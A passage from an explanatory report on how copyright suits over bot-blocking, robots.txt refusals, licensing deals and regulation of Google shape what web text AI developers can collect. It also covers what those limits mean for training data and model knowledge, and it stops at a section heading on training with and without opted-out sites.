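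An appeal in the Second Circuit could settle much of this for New York. Yout, whose software saves audio and video from YouTube, sued the Recording Industry Association of America to establish that its product was legal, and lost in 2022. The trial judge found that YouTube has an access control, partly because the site has no download button and its terms of service restrict users to streaming. Yout and its supporters object that a missing button is not a technological measure, and that the ruling threatens many useful programs that work similarly. The appeal was still pending in May 2026.

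People can see the material on YouTube and behind SearchGuard without paying, but the defendants in the YouTube cases have a better argument that the barrier only controls copying. YouTube sends the video to the viewer's screen and tries to stop the viewer from saving it, which looks like control over copying. SearchGuard blocks a suspected bot from receiving anything. A court could accept Engelmayer's reasoning about SearchGuard and still hold that YouTube's cipher only controls copying.

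### Public pages and industrial scraping

Critics object that these lawsuits use copyright law to control who may read public pages. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, describes attempts to put toll booths on the open web that target AI companies but also shut out other people. SerpApi's *Google tried again. We're moving to dismiss their claims a second time* argues that the law covers decrypting or bypassing protection, not "reading a page that is open to every browser on earth".

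Copyright does not protect facts, but a barrier against bots blocks the whole page, including any facts on it. A program collecting one date from a results page has to pass the same test as one collecting every licensed photograph. Gonzalez Rogers's ruling limits this problem by excluding pages with no copyrighted content, but a program cannot identify those pages before opening them.

SerpApi also argues that the possible damages are too large for Congress to have intended the law to work this way. It calculates that the minimum of $200 per violation, applied to the searches Google alleges, would total $7.06 trillion, more than 100,000 times what the company could pay from several years of revenue. A court might see the figure differently, since it mainly reflects the number of violations Google alleges, about 35 billion.

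Website owners reply that they need protection from large-scale scraping. Reddit (2025) alleged that SerpApi and two other companies opened almost three billion Google results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025. Google argues in *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping* that disguised scrapers give websites no choice about being scraped, whereas Google's crawler follows their instructions. Google also pays for some of the material that SerpApi resells, including a reported $60 million a year to Reddit. If sites cannot enforce a test that only affects bots, some may put everything behind a login, which would also keep out human readers.

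The sites have a real grievance, but Section 1201 is poorly suited to it because the law does not distinguish between three billion disguised visits and one. A volunteer who gets past a bot test to check one quotation may have violated the same provision as a company that copies a whole site to resell it. Trespass claims and the New York bill against disguised crawlers at least require some harm or burden to the site.

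### Back to the hospital article

Newspapers may have an easier case than Google or Reddit. The hospital article is plainly a copyrighted work, and if the newspaper's own staff wrote it, the newspaper normally owns the copyright and can authorise its own barrier. It would then have little difficulty with the two elements on which Google lost. It would still have to show that the barrier controls access, and Engelmayer's reasoning supports it on that point even if human readers can open the article free.

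The strength of a legal claim depends partly on the type of barrier. A server that withholds the text until a subscriber logs in uses a conventional access control. A paywall that only hides the text with a browser script gives the newspaper a weaker claim, because a crawler that never runs the script may not have bypassed anything. A bot-blocking service falls between the two. It withholds the page, but a crawler's operator could argue that the service is a general security tool that blocks bots from every page, whether or not the page contains copyrighted material. Gonzalez Rogers rejected a version of that argument in July. Search Engine Journal reports that, in her view, SearchGuard did not have to be aimed narrowly at copyrighted material.

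Fair use may protect a fact-checker who quotes one sentence from the article, but it may not protect a tool that disguised itself to get the page, at least in courts that don't require a link between getting past the barrier and copyright infringement. Buying the page from a scraping service might not avoid the problem. Engelmayer let Reddit proceed against Perplexity as well as its supplier, because Perplexity allegedly set the search parameters and ran the queries itself. Many automated fact-checking tools get search results from outside services in much the same way.

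## Which sites shut AI crawlers out, and has that changed the training data?

Some site owners already refuse AI crawlers rather than wait for the lawsuits over bot tests, which may take years. Their robots.txt files are public, so researchers can count the refusals. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues made an early large count across about 14,000 domains that had supplied text to the corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Nearly 4,000 were the biggest sources in those corpora, and the other 10,000 were chosen at random.

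They measured the text in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, and counted a token as restricted if its site completely barred at least one of the main AI or archiving crawlers. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora were restricted. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7% overall and more than 28% among C4's largest and best-maintained sources. Terms of service that restrict crawling or AI use covered 45% of C4.

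Developers who have a copy of C4's 2019 text still have all of it. The figures estimate how much a developer would lose by crawling the same sites again and obeying their current rules, and the loss depends on the developer. Among C4's largest sources, the sites that barred OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, compared with 13.3% for those that barred Common Crawl and 4.1% for those that barred Meta.

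Restrictions grew most on news sites. Among the biggest sources in the three corpora, the restricted share of news text rose from 3% to nearly 45% in a year. Longpre's team expected crawlers that follow the restrictions to collect less text from news sites and forums, and more from company websites and online shops.

### Blocking in 2026

Newer counts vary widely by type of site. FT Strategies, a consultancy that advises publishers, read the robots.txt files of 70 large publishers on 14 July 2026. It found 57 that completely block at least one AI crawler. GPTBot is blocked by 39 and OAI-SearchBot by only 16, while all 70 allow Googlebot at least some access. The sample favours publishers that have publicly debated licensing and crawler access, so it probably overstates how common blocking is among publishers in general.

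AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) looks at the wider web, covering the 10,000 most popular sites on 25 November. AnswerIndex could retrieve a robots.txt file from 6,368 of them, and 16.8% of those sites block GPTBot. It first reported 25.2%, because it counted 715 sites whose servers refused its request for the file as blocking every bot. It corrected the figure because RFC 9309 lets a crawler treat such a refusal as if the site had no robots.txt. But a server that refuses a survey program's request may also refuse GPTBot's, so the lower figure probably understates how many sites are closed in practice.

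Young software companies, which want people to find them, are at the other extreme. When Mehri and colleagues read the files of 569 startups in October 2026, 82% mentioned no AI crawler. Only 18 sites blocked a training crawler, and three blocked an AI search crawler. The researchers run a company that sells measurements of how visible businesses are in AI answers.

| Sites | Date | Block GPTBot | Block OAI-SearchBot |
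|---|---|---|---|
| 70 large publishers (FT Strategies) | July 2026 | 56% | 23% |
| 6,368 popular sites (AnswerIndex) | November 2026 | 16.8% | 6.7% |
| 569 startups (Mehri and colleagues) | October 2026 | 1.9% | 0.5% at most |

Some publishers have switched from refusing listed bots to refusing every bot they have not approved. The new rule also covers bots they have never heard of, such as a new fact-checking tool. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that Dow Jones made this change in May 2026 for the *Journal* and its other consumer news sites. The *Journal* still admits more than 60 bots, including three from OpenAI, which has a licence. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers now refuse bots by default, among them Reuters and *The Register*.

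Archives are losing access too. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) follows reports that *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* had begun blocking the Internet Archive because they feared AI companies would take their articles from it. The Archive runs the Wayback Machine, which Longpre's team relied on.

### Refusals that nobody chose

A line in robots.txt may reflect a software company's decision more than the site owner's. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share of sites opting out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

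Most of the Czech refusals come from Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops and writes their robots.txt files. In August or early September 2026, it began adding a line against AI training unless the shop's owner chose otherwise. Lawenda calculates that without that line, the Czech share would be 0.84%. On the platforms in the study that refuse by default, 60% to 95% of sites carry the refusal, compared with no more than 2.1% where the owner has to switch it on. It is unsettled whether European law treats a platform's default as the rightsholder's decision.

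Lawenda also found that surveys undercount opt-outs when they take their list of sites from recent Common Crawl archives, because sites that block CCBot rarely appear there. In a random sample from Slovakia's official register of domains, 4.30% of the working sites opted out, compared with 2.94% of those on the Common Crawl list, so the list understated the opt-out rate by about a third.

In all five countries, popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as other sites. The effect on training data therefore depends on which popular sites opt out.

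### Reliable outlets block more

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) uses robots.txt files collected in September 2025 from the million sites that Chrome users visit most. Of these sites, 10.6% completely block GPTBot, as do 25.2% of the top thousand. Only 4% of shopping sites block it, compared with more than 14% of news and politics sites.

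The researchers then looked at 3,668 news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check, a private organisation, had rated for political leaning and factual accuracy.

| Rating of the outlet | Share that block GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

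In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) found a similar gap between 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones and 9.1% of the misinformation ones completely bar at least one AI bot. Many misinformation sites have no such file. Across all working sites, the shares are about 58% and 7%.

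In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of the reputable sites blocked at least one AI bot. By January 2024, half of them did. Blocking of GPTBot then held at about 52% from May 2024 to May 2025, while the share blocking ClaudeBot rose from 6.5% to 42%. By then, publishers that had already blocked one AI company were mostly adding others.

Because both studies rely on Media Bias/Fact Check, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If its raters tend to give high marks to large professional newsrooms, the gap may partly reflect money. A newspaper with subscribers and lawyers has more to protect than a site that wants its stories to spread as widely as possible. Steinacker-Olsztyn's team found that popularity did not explain the whole gap, but they left business models and organisation size for later work. Whatever the reason for the gap, the articles are missing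 from the training corpus.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also measured sites' political leanings without relying on the rater. They used earlier research that had linked half a million Twitter accounts to American voter registrations and recorded which websites Democrats and Republicans shared. Of the sites that both parties shared in similar numbers, 18.5% block GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of those shared mostly by Democrats and 7.0% of those shared mostly by Republicans. In September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the balanced and partisan sites blocked Common Crawl's bot at almost the same low rate.

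This measure supports the finding that partisan sites are more open to AI crawlers, but not the large difference between left and right in the table. That difference may come from how the rater sorts outlets or which outlets it covers.

Robots.txt files also don't show whether a server actually refuses a crawler. Steinacker-Olsztyn's team requested each site's home page under ClaudeBot's name and compared the response with the one their own crawler had received. ClaudeBot was refused by 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the others. The gap between the groups returned when the team used an older name associated with Anthropic, which 18.0% of the reputable sites and 10.2% of the others refused.

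Of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both crawler names, only one also barred both in robots.txt, compared with almost half of the reputable sites that refused both. This may be because a hosting company or bot-blocking service made the decision for many of the misinformation sites, as Shoptet did for Czech shops.

### An example with 200 articles

Suppose a developer wants one article from each of 100 outlets with high factual ratings and 100 with low ones. Its crawler obeys robots.txt, as the large companies' training bots mostly did in tests. At the blocking rates Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found for GPTBot, it would collect about 45 articles from the first group and 96 from the second. Blocking alone would reduce the highly rated outlets' share of the articles from 50% to about 32%.

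The example counts every outlet equally, but a national newspaper may publish more in a day than a conspiracy site does in a month. It also leaves out other ways the developer could get the articles, such as an older archive, a copy on another site or a licence. It starts from an even split, which no real corpus is likely to have.

Server-level blocking could reduce the effect. Suppose a quarter of the sites in each group block the crawler at the server, and the reliable ones that do so all refuse it in robots.txt already. The developer then keeps its 45 reliable articles but loses about a quarter of the unreliable ones, so the reliable share rises to about 38%. If the server blocks instead remove a quarter of the remaining articles in each group, the share stays at 32%.

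### Has FineWeb changed?

FineWeb is useful for checking whether training data has changed, because each part comes from a dated Common Crawl snapshot. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared text from 2020 with text from 2025.

| Share of FineWeb text | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| From outlets rated high for factual reporting | 0.46% | 0.26% |
| From hyperpartisan sites, judged by who shares them | 27.7% | 31.0% |
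| From hyperpartisan right outlets, according to the rater | 19.3% | 24.8% |
| From hyperpartisan left outlets, according to the rater | 18.9% | 22.4% |

These percentages are almost certainly shares of different totals. The hyperpartisan figures are probably shares of the text from sites with a political score, because political sites cannot supply nearly a third of a corpus made up largely of blogs, shops and company pages. The first row looks like a share of all the text, and it is small compared with the amount of news in such corpora. Longpre's annotators classed about 11% of C4 and 23% of Dolma as news or periodicals, so most news text probably comes from outlets that lack a high rating or that the rater never assessed.

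Blocking is large enough to account for the changes. About 48% of the reputable sites in Steinacker-Olsztyn's study barred Common Crawl's bot in May 2025. If a 2020 crawl had lost 48% of its text from high-rated outlets, those outlets' share of the crawl would have dropped from 0.46% to about 0.24%, close to the 0.26% that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured. Similarly, removing 18.5% of the balanced text and about 7% of the hyperpartisan text would raise the hyperpartisan share from 27.7% to 30.4%, close to the measured 31.0%.

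Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim a cause, and the match in size does not prove one. Their comparison starts in 2020, three years before most of the blocking, so some of the change may have happened before GPTBot existed. Outlets may also have closed or put up paywalls, partisan sites may have published more, and Common Crawl may have changed which sites it visits. A stronger test would follow the same outlets over time and compare those that blocked CCBot with similar ones that did not.

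The result also seems to depend on which dates are compared. In their discussion, the researchers compare the years before 2023 with the years after and find much larger changes. Hyperpartisan left sites gained 54.6% in relative terms and hyperpartisan right sites 43.5%, while balanced sites lost 11.3%. If those are shares of one total, partisan sites must have supplied only about a fifth of it before 2023, well under the 27.7% for 2020. The partisan share apparently varies a good deal between snapshots, so comparing any two is unreliable.

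The corpus now contains a larger share of educational text, which goes against the idea that blocking is ruining it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took 10,000 samples from every release since 2015 and scored them with a Hugging Face model that rates educational quality from 0 to 5. The share scoring at least 3, the threshold for Hugging Face's FineWeb-Edu collection, rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

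The educational score rose even though many good sources had blocked crawlers. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from sites that, by August 2025, barred Common Crawl from those pages. Other educational pages evidently took their place. But the score measures whether a page would be useful for teaching, not whether it is true or current. A clear explanation of how hospitals borrow money would pass, while a short news report that one hospital owes $40 million might not.

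### What Common Crawl removes

Common Crawl's public registry lists site owners that have asked it to stop crawling their pages. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the registry includes the BBC, *The Guardian* and *Le Monde*, and that a single entry from the News/Media Alliance covers more than 900 news sites. In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade body for American publishers, sent Common Crawl a legal letter demanding that it stop collecting protected articles from the trade body's members and remove those already in the archive.

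Common Crawl's director, Skrenta (2025), explains in *Setting the Record Straight* that the organisation cannot edit its archive files without breaking them. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl filters the publisher's pages out of later crawls and hides the old ones from its public search tools. A search that returns "no captures" therefore does not show that the page has gone from the underlying files. Common Crawl had agreed to remove articles from *The New York Times* and from Danish publishers, but Press Gazette reports that *The Atlantic* still found material from both in November 2025. According to MediaPost, the News/Media Alliance has also complained that Common Crawl neither removes old articles nor confirms that it will.

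Skrenta objects to wider deletion because the archive serves many people besides AI developers. *Robots.txt Is Having a Moment* (Hingle and Knodel, 2025) mentions researchers who use it to monitor censorship and detect phishing. Deleting the articles from the raw files would deprive those researchers of them too, while developers who had already downloaded the files would keep their copies.

Because the old files remain available, blocking mostly keeps recent news out of training data. A corpus built from many years of snapshots may hold plenty of reliable reporting from before 2023 but much less from afterwards. Longpre's team predicted this shift towards older material. An average over the whole corpus would hide much of the change.

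### Reweighting what is left

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that developers measure which kinds of site refuse crawlers and adjust their sampling to compensate, much as a pollster gives extra weight to young respondents when too few young people answer.

To restore the even split in the 200-article example, the developer could use each of the 45 reliable articles about twice, or keep only 45 of the 96 unreliable ones and discard the rest. Repeated text adds less than new text would. Developers already make such choices when they filter a crawl, so a source's share of the web is a poor guide to its share of the finished corpus.

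Weighting works well only if the outlets that remain resemble the ones that left, and they may not. If national newspapers with subscribers block crawlers and free local sites do not, giving the local sites extra weight will restore the right amount of reliable news but leave too little foreign reporting. Weighting also can't recover a fact that only a blocked outlet reported, such as the hospital's debt.

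Someone also has to decide which sources are reliable. A developer that relied on Media Bias/Fact Check would build one private organisation's judgements, including its political ones, into its model. Blocking rates also differ by popularity, topic and country, so the developer could avoid some of this by weighting on those instead, but popular sites are not necessarily accurate. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti propose reweighting but do not test it, leaving its effect on a model's accuracy and political balance to future research.

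## What do licensing deals open, and to whom?

If the newspaper with the hospital story refuses a developer's crawler, the developer can still offer to pay. Since 2023 AI companies have bought access from some of the largest publishers, usually on confidential terms. FT Strategies found public evidence of 30 relationships between publishers and AI or AI-search products, not counting any secret deals.

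### What a publisher sells

A licence can cover some uses of an article and exclude others. The newspaper might license its archive for training, or only for fine-tuning, a later round of training for a narrower purpose. It might let a chatbot retrieve current articles and limit how much of each one an answer may show. According to FT Strategies, contracts also specify the titles, products and countries they cover. OpenAI could therefore have permission to summarise the hospital article in ChatGPT for readers in Britain, but not to train on it anywhere.

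The parties also have to agree on how to calculate payment. With a fixed annual fee, the newspaper gets its money even if nobody asks about the hospital, but it earns nothing extra if millions do. With payment per use, it earns more when its articles are used more, but only the AI company knows how often its answers drew on an article, so contracts can include usage reports and audit rights. Under a revenue share, the publisher's income depends on how well the product sells. Perplexity announced such a scheme in August 2025, promising publishers 80% of the revenue from Comet Plus, a $5-a-month subscription.

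Reddit's deals are unusually well documented because the company had to describe its finances to investors before selling shares in 2024. Its filing listed data licences agreed that January, worth $203 million in total over two to three years. Google's licence, reportedly worth $60 million a year, gives it a live feed of posts that it may display and train on. In May 2024, OpenAI agreed to similar live access so that ChatGPT could show Reddit content on recent topics, and it became a Reddit advertising partner. Reddit and OpenAI did not publish a price for their deal. The licence money goes to Reddit rather than to the users who wrote the posts.

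News publishers' prices mostly come from press reports. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, gives three:

| Publisher | AI company | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year |
| Bennett, Coleman and Co (*Times of India*) | OpenAI | About $5 million a year |
| Indian Express Group | OpenAI | $3 million a year |

The contracts may cover different titles and uses, and News Corp's figure is a maximum, so the tenfold gap does not show that Meta values an American article ten times as much as OpenAI values an Indian one.

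### Who has signed and who is suing

Many large publishers do both. The table gives examples as of November 2026.

| Publisher | Has a deal with | Is suing |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI, Meta | Brave |
| *The New York Times* | Amazon | OpenAI, Microsoft, Brave |
| CNN | Google | Perplexity |
| USA Today Co | Meta (reported) | OpenAI |
| *Folha* (Brazil) | OpenAI, Google | Settled with OpenAI |
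| Reach (Britain) | Google | |
| Nine Entertainment (Australia) | Microsoft | |
| *Seattle Times*, *Newsday* | | OpenAI |

*Folha* ended its lawsuit by signing a licence, so suing can be a way to bargain over price. Publishers have more recently brought cases against Brave, which makes a web browser and runs its own search index. News Corp accuses Brave of scraping articles and selling them to AI companies. If the publishers win, smaller AI tools that buy search results instead of crawling the web themselves may lose a supplier.

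The recent deals in Tobitt's list are all with large media groups. Local newspapers appear mainly as plaintiffs. More than 30 American local publishers, which together own 400 titles, have sued OpenAI and Microsoft. A developer has little reason to pay lawyers to negotiate with one small newspaper whose archive would make up a tiny part of a training corpus.

The deals described here mostly cover English text. *Folha* adds some Portuguese, and *El País*, whose owner is a Perplexity partner, adds some Spanish. Both Indian groups also publish in Hindi and Marathi, but it is unclear from the reported prices whether OpenAI's deals include those titles. None of these deals is with an African publisher. FT Strategies' records cover only 30 publisher websites, too few to measure the gaps by language.

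### Robots.txt may not match the contract

Some publishers open their sites to the companies that pay them. *The Wall Street Journal* refuses unlisted bots but admits OpenAI's under its owner's licensing deal. *Time*, which also has a deal with OpenAI, admits them too. In Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (2025), an unnamed publisher said it had blocked all bots by default and would let AI companies use its content only under a licence.

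Other publishers block their own AI partners' crawlers. *USA Today* blocks two of Meta's bots despite its reported deal, and *El País* blocks PerplexityBot. The Associated Press, which has a contract with OpenAI, blocks GPTBot and restricts OpenAI's other two bots to parts of its site. FT Strategies points out that partners may receive articles through a private feed instead.

Counts of sites that block AI crawlers can therefore overstate how much content a licensed developer has lost access to. They are a better guide to what unlicensed developers can collect, provided those developers obey robots.txt.

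### Do deals and blocks change the answers?

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, tested this in October and November 2025. It used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate 100 news queries, on subjects from politics to sport, and put them to four AI tools. One was Google's AI Overviews, which shows summaries above search results and did so for only 61 of the queries.

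The researchers analysed more than 2,500 links in the text of the answers, counting repeated links once. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, reports each outlet's share of the links to news publishers, while IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) gives the share of answers that cited each outlet.

| Tool | Top news source | Share of news links | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
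| ChatGPT | *The Guardian* | 27% | 58% |
| Gemini | *The Guardian* | 37% | 53% |
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | 52.5% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 36% |

The BBC's results are good evidence that blocking crawlers affects which outlets AI products cite. The BBC disallows AI crawlers in robots.txt, and neither ChatGPT nor Gemini cited it once. But it was the top source in Google's AI Overviews, which it could not opt out of at the time without risking its visibility in Google's search results. Google also runs Gemini, so a general preference for other outlets cannot easily explain the difference.

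Perplexity cited the BBC more than any other outlet even though the BBC blocks its crawler. Perplexity told critics that it respects robots.txt but also works with outside crawlers, and that it had changed its agreements so that those crawlers would respect robots.txt too. A publisher's block affects the answers only if the AI company's suppliers also honour it.

The evidence that deals matter is weaker. *The Guardian* has a contract with OpenAI and was ChatGPT's top source, but it had an even larger share of the links in Gemini, which that contract does not cover. It also has a large free website, which could explain its prominence in both. News Corp's deal with OpenAI includes *The Sun*, yet ChatGPT cited the paper in only 1% of answers. A better test would give a chatbot the same queries before and after a deal began.

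An earlier test also suggested that a deal may do little. In March 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked for the source. ChatGPT correctly identified one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner, Hearst, had a deal with OpenAI. This test measured whether a chatbot could find a known article, while IPPR measured which outlets it chose. Search tools have changed a lot since both tests.

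IPPR calls its experiment small-scale and warns that the sources AI tools cite "can change overnight". Its finding that a few outlets dominate is better supported than any explanation for it. Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, used IPPR's figures to calculate the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which economists use to measure concentration. The index sums the squares of each outlet's percentage share, so the maximum is 10,000. *The Guardian*'s 37% of Gemini's news links contributes 1,369 points. Nielsen found AI answers much more concentrated than other ways of reaching news.

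Links also reveal little about training. For the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *AI News Audit*, researchers at McGill University in Montreal asked four AI models about 2,267 Canadian news stories in February and March 2026. When the models answered from their training data, they named no source 82% of the time. Citation counts therefore usually wouldn't show whether a training licence had changed what those models learned.

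### Google's two roles

Publishers can refuse OpenAI's bots and lose little traffic. Chowdhury puts Google's share of referral traffic at roughly 88%, and cites Cloudflare figures from mid-2026 showing that Google's crawlers fetched about five pages for every visitor Google sent back, while OpenAI's fetched several hundred. The gap is very large, although Cloudflare sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers, and its figures may miss some visitors who arrive from apps.

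The Google-Extended setting in robots.txt covers Gemini but not AI Overviews, so a newspaper that wanted readers to find the hospital story through Google had to let Google summarise it, even though the summary might keep those readers away. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults. When a search produced an AI summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches and a source cited in the summary in 1%. When it did not, they clicked an ordinary result in 15%. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference, since people may ask different kinds of questions in the searches that produce them.

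Britain was the first country to require Google to let publishers keep pages in search while withholding them from its AI products. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the national competition regulator, imposed the requirement on 3 June 2026. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) covers training, fine-tuning and retrieval. Google may not lower a site's ranking for opting out, and it must credit the publishers it uses, with clear links. The rules apply to answers shown to people in Britain, wherever the publisher is based. Most of them took effect on 3 December 2026, and Google has until 3 March 2027 to add controls for individual pages.

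Many publishers, including the BBC and *The Guardian*'s owner, wanted the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI. They argued that with a setting inside Google's systems, they would have to trust Google to apply it. The CMA replied that it would have to monitor Google's internal use of the pages either way, and that crawling the whole web twice would cost much more. Googlebot already accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025.

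The order does not require Google to pay anyone. The CMA expects the opt-out to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations, and may take further steps towards a "fair exchange of value". But a newspaper that refuses alone gains little bargaining power. If the newspaper withholds the hospital story and a rival has rewritten it, Google can summarise the rival's version, and the newspaper loses its link in the summary without getting its readers back. Google has a stronger reason to pay if many publishers refuse together.

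Google said it would offer the new controls worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026). The European Commission is considering whether that is enough. In December 2025, it opened an investigation into whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers or gives itself privileged access to their work, which would put rival AI developers at a disadvantage. The case also covers YouTube. According to DW, the Commission is concerned that uploaders must let Google use their videos, while YouTube's policies forbid rival developers from training on them.

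In July 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they would use Google's opt-out and what would influence their decision. The answers could determine the outcome of the case, according to The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). The Commission has no deadline and can fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

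French publishers have filed two more complaints since Google launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* that a press association asked the national competition authority in August to make Google pay for the summaries. On 29 October, five associations submitted their evidence to the European Commission. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that the associations' public statement contains no traffic figures. Outsiders therefore cannot yet judge how much the summaries have harmed French sites.

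### Charging by the page

A small publisher that cannot negotiate a contract might still sell access automatically. Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl lets a site allow, block or charge each AI crawler it can identify. When a crawler requests a page that costs money, the server returns the web's standard "payment required" code and a price. If the crawler's operator agrees, Cloudflare collects the payment and passes it to the publisher.

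The service began as a private test in July 2025 and was still in testing in September 2026, according to Chowdhury. Cloudflare has also started to doubt that publishers should charge per fetch. Suppose an answer engine pays one cent to fetch the hospital article, stores it and uses it in 10,000 answers. The newspaper earns one cent, but it would earn a dollar if it charged a hundredth of a cent per answer. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced an experiment called Pay Per Use, which charges per answer, with the AI search companies Ceramic.ai and You.com, neither of which is among the largest developers.

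Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard launched in September 2025, lets a site publish licence terms without depending on one company's network. The site adds a line to robots.txt with the address of a file containing the terms. These can allow free use with credit, or require a subscription, a fee per crawl or a fee each time a model uses the content in an answer. Reddit, Yahoo and Medium were early supporters. By December 2025, when version 1.0 came out, the organisers counted more than 1,500 supporting organisations.

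Most of those supporters want to sell content, and no large AI developer was among the launch backers. The RSL file, like a Disallow line, can't enforce its own terms, so a site can't make a crawler pay unless it can also withhold the page. Money reaching publishers would be evidence that the schemes are being used, but neither has published figures that show much of it.

### Who can afford a licence?

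IPPR reports that publishers expect traffic from search engines to fall by 43% over three years, which would reduce their income from advertising and subscriptions and increase their need for licensing fees. A contract that pays for current articles gives an AI company a reason to care whether publishers keep reporting. It also gives the company lawful access while courts decide whether retrieval is fair use, and it can set out how to correct errors.

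Peter Csathy, an AI commentator quoted by Brookings, estimated in January 2025 that the major AI companies had spent about $1 billion on content licences, only 0.1% of their expected spending on AI. The News Corp and Indian deals have since added to that. The money could still fund a lot of reporting at the publishers that receive it while doing nothing for a local newspaper.

Licensing deals can also protect the largest developers from competition. Meta can afford $50 million a year for one publisher's work, but a university laboratory or a new search company cannot. Each contract supports publishers' claims of market harm, which could weaken the fair use defence of developers that cannot pay. Google has had a further advantage because its search crawler collected for free what other companies had to license. Cloudflare estimates that Google can reach about twice as much information as the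 leading AI companies. The British opt-out could narrow that gap, but Google can easily afford to license what publishers withdraw.

### Collective licensing

IPPR proposes that the government help news organisations license their work together. Under collective licensing, one body negotiates for many owners, collects the fees and divides them, as music societies do for songs played on the radio. The AI company signs one contract instead of hundreds, and a village newspaper can take part without its own lawyers. RSL's organisers have set up a non-profit collective on this model. Unlike India's proposed compulsory licence, a voluntary scheme lets owners stay out.

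The right to stay out of the collective is also a weakness, because News Corp might earn more by negotiating alone, and a collective without the most popular titles would have less to sell. Publishers would need to satisfy competition authorities that they were not simply fixing prices. IPPR also wants the CMA to use its powers to get Google to negotiate, since the company might otherwise refuse.

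How the money is divided matters as much as the total. If Gemini's payments to news publishers were proportional to the citations IPPR counted, *The Guardian* would receive 37% of the money. A small newspaper that broke the hospital story might get nothing if Gemini cited a national paper's rewrite. The collective could reserve part of the money for local or original reporting, but its large members would have to accept a smaller share of the money than of the citations.

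A collective could also sell a cheap licence for research and fact-checking. A single publisher has little to gain from negotiating with a small charity that wants to open a few hundred of its articles a year. A collective that already handled rights for thousands of titles could offer the charity standard terms, although the publishers would still have to let the charity's program through their bot-blocking services.

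## Do models know less when restricted sources are left out?

If a developer respects the newspaper's refusal and does not buy a licence, it has to train its model without the hospital story. The model could lose general ability, such as reading, reasoning or writing code. It could also lose particular facts, such as what the hospital owes, or its answers could become slanted towards one political side or one culture's view. One of these effects can occur without the others. For example, a model trained without the article can still explain a balance sheet, and a model that gives the correct debt figure may still repeat its remaining sources' view of who is to blame.

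Small models seem to keep their general ability when trained without the sites that opted out, and the evidence is strongest on this point. There is some evidence that models lose obscure facts. None of the main training experiments has measured whether opt-outs give a model a political slant.

### Why missing text may not matter

Most facts appear on many sites. Suppose half of all sites opt out, each independently. A fact that only one site reported has a 50% chance of disappearing from the corpus. The chance is about 3% for a fact on five sites and 0.1% for a fact on ten. But newspapers tend to block crawlers together, so a fact that only newspapers reported has a higher chance of disappearing than this.

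Copies of restricted articles also survive on other sites. For *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) searched a large corpus for documents that shared a run of 50 words with articles from *The New York Times*. When they removed every site that had opted out, including the *Times* itself, the share of matching documents fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%. Many of the remaining matches were republished articles, including one about a Google quantum computing laboratory that appeared on a personal blog.

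Filtering changes a corpus much more than opt-outs do. FineWeb-Edu, which Fan's team used, keeps roughly a tenth of FineWeb's text, and opt-outs then removed 8% of what was left. Developers can also repeat good sources and add knowledge in later rounds of training. A chatbot that retrieves pages may not need to have learned a fact in training.

The loss should be largest where these substitutes are scarce. One newspaper may be the only source for a local fact, and a few publishers may hold most of the good text in a specialist field. Languages with few speakers have less text to replace what is left out. Knowledge of recent events is also at risk because old crawls cannot cover them.

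### Training with and without the opted-out sites

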